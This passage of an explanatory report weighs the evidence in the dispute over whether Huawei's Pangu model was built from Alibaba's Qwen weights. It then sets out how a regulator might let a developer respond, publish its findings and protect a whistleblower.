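*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) later found weaknesses in the measure by testing it on small models with known histories. The measure gave 0.950 to two models that started from different random weights, and 0.489 to a model and its own descendant after further training on computer code. HonestAGI had warned that the method might fail on models with fewer than a billion weights, so these results don't show that it fails on models of Pangu's size. On models with 7 billion weights, the same tests correctly matched fine-tuned versions with their parent.

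Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared larger models in *Who Built This Model?* and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Scores for independently trained pairs overlapped substantially with those for pairs from the same series, even around 0.92. Models fine-tuned from a shared parent scored at least 0.999. Pangu's 0.927 is well below that, but heavy further training could have moved a copied model further from its parent than fine-tuning does. The two studies' numbers may also not be directly comparable because of the rescaling. The similarity is still evidence for HonestAGI's claim, but weaker than its paper suggested.

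#### The anonymous account

An anonymous author who claimed to work on the Pangu team then published a long account on GitHub, *盘古之殇* (roughly "The Tragedy of Pangu"; hw-whistleblower, 2025), and a copy was on a Chinese forum by 6 July. The account opens with details meant to prove that the author worked at Huawei, including the names of managers and internal units, Saturday work in Suzhou, and an afternoon tea that once included crayfish. Like the engineer's access to the job list, these details suggest an insider but are poor evidence of how the model was trained.

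As summarised in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), the author alleged that the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken other companies' trained weights and presented the results as its own progress. It allegedly used Qwen first and then DeepSeek-V3, a model from another Chinese developer, to produce a version of Pangu with 718 billion weights, while a different team struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's chips. The author had "heard from colleagues" that the lab deliberately trained on dirty data to remove traces of Qwen.

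That last claim is hearsay, like the engineer's claim about pretraining. The account also appeared no more than two days after HonestAGI's analysis, so the author may have read it first, and it would be a mistake to count the two as independent evidence that Pangu came from Qwen. The fingerprint analysis tested only the 72-billion-parameter model, so it does not support the allegation about DeepSeek.

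#### Huawei's reply and what stayed open

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had licensed and labelled that code properly. Zhang reports that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, which fits its statement, but developers can reuse code without using Qwen's weights.

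HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though a copy survived in an internet archive, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. The lab's director left Huawei in March 2026, but he had reportedly founded a startup, so his departure is hardly evidence either way. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reported no resolution of the dispute.

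| Claim | Main evidence | Outcome under the three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei reused some open-source code | Copyright notice; Huawei's own statement | Confirmed |
| Pangu Pro MoE began from Qwen's weights | Similar weights; anonymous account | Undetermined |
| The 718-billion model began from DeepSeek-V3 | Anonymous account | Undetermined |
| The lab trained on dirty data to hide the source | What the author heard from colleagues | Undetermined |

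The earliest checkpoints could probably have settled the second claim, because a model built from Qwen would have been competent almost from the start. Huawei could have shown those files to an outside examiner without publishing them.

### Letting the developer answer, and publishing the result

Before publishing a finding against the developer, the regulator should show it the evidence and give it time to respond. The SEC's staff usually does something similar by sending a "Wells notice", which tells a company what charges the staff intends to recommend and lets the company argue against them. In the invented case, the regulator can ask about the half-documented reinforcement-learning job without mentioning the engineer, because the job appears in the developer's own account.

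Suppose the developer answers that the job ran at a quarter of the chips' top speed, not the half that the regulator had assumed, and a supervised rerun confirms this. The job then did need 20 million chip-hours. The unexplained total falls back to 5.8 million, too little for the alleged run, and the ratio of 8 no longer applies. If the regulator assumes a ratio of 0.2 for an account this complete, the probability falls from 93% to 24%. The witness who described training from random weights would then need a second interview, because the witness's account and the chip-hour total can both be right only if the run was smaller than the engineer said.

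The published finding should state the outcome for each claim, the wording of the pause, the standard of proof, the types of record checked, what the regulator couldn't check, and the developer's response. The calculation belongs in a confidential annex, because a line such as "employee who saw the job list" would help the developer identify the insider. The published version should also omit launch settings, and it should name individuals only if the regulator has made a separate finding about them.

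A regulator that clears a company should say so explicitly, not just close the investigation. When the SEC's staff closes a case without charges, it may send a letter, but the standard wording warns that the letter doesn't exonerate the recipient. If the allegation became public, the regulator should announce the clearance just as publicly and say what it covers, for example "no pretraining in any hall rented from this provider during the pause". If it never became public, the company should decide whether to publish the clearance. Once the time for appeals has passed, the regulator should also return or destroy any trade secrets it no longer needs.

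The regulator should tell the engineer the outcome before the public learns it. If the report was an honest mistake, the regulator should explain the mistake as fully as it can without revealing the developer's secrets, because an engineer who gets no explanation may take the same story to a newspaper. The engineer's name should stay in the locked file, since a company that has just been cleared may still look for the person who reported it. The regulator should also record which parts of the account the logs confirmed, because a later report from the same person would deserve more weight on those details.
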